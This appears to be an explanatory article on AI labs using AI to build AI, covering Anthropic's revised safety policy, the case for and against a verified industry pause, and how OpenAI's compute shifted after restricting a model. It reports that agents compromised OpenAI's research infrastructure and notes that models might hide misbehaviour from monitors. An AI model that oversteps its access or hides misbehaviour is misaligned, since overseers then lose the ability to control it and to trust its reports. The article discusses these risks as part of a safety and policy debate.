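Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting the industry-wide standards alone. An earlier version of its policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic can still pause, and it has promised to follow stricter standards if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

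The new policy is more realistic about competition but makes the threshold less restrictive. A company that reaches the threshold must monitor and report more, but it can continue developing AI at full speed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

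### Where the chips went when OpenAI restricted a model

OpenAI has reported restricting some of its research after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July 2026, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It restored the service with much stricter controls and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Most of the chips still running experiments on Astra-class models were used to test safety and security improvements.

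The 7 August restriction was narrower and confined Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the decline.

These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the compute OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction probably slowed work on the strongest model, but it hardly reduced the amount of research. Some of what researchers learned on the other models may also have helped them with Astra later.

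One week at one company is too little evidence for a general conclusion, but idle chips are expensive, so companies have a clear incentive to keep them in use. Restricting a particular model is therefore likely to redirect research more than reduce it. A rule meant to slow AI progress as a whole would have to cover total compute or what companies may use it for.

### Whether to slow down

Leaders of both companies have said they want the industry to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, naming AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. Kahn (2026) reported that same month, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that Pachocki also hoped the industry would slow down.

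Anthropic supports having the option of a pause that companies can verify. In *When AI builds itself*, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could check that they had. Such a pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

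Verification is the hardest part of a coordinated pause. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that training chips have many other uses, and that a company which secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but building the systems and trust to do so took decades. A company could pause immediately on its own, but Anthropic expects this would mostly change who is ahead.

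Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to pause first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by using AI to build better AI. Anthropic's argument about reckless competitors could still be right, but it also serves the company's financial interests. OpenAI's two-week halt in July shows that a company can stop part of its training on its own when it has a specific danger to fix, though a pause of a year or more would cost far more.

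The main reason to slow down is that safety research and institutions may not keep up. OpenAI admits that it can't assume safety will progress as fast as capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Anthropic fears that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. Governments, courts and workers also need time to respond.

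People inside the companies may lose control more gradually. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. If a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people may make the most dangerous decisions with little oversight.

Besides the risk of helping less careful developers, the best argument against slowing down is that the same agents can do safety research. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also help solve alignment, secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. It sees this as a reason to develop such systems, but not as proof that rapid recursive self-improvement is desirable.

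The strength of this argument depends on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Chan and colleagues warn that it may not, because safety is harder to measure and a model might hide its misbehaviour. The agents' success on the weak supervision problem transferred poorly to a production model, so faster research on measurable problems may not help with the most important ones.

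Companies could slow down by limiting training that makes their strongest models more capable, while leaving agents and chips available for safety research. OpenAI suggests that discussions about pacing should consider how best to use compute that is subject to new controls. In August, its researchers mostly moved that compute to training and experiments on other models, so a company that wanted to use it for safety research would probably have to reserve it.
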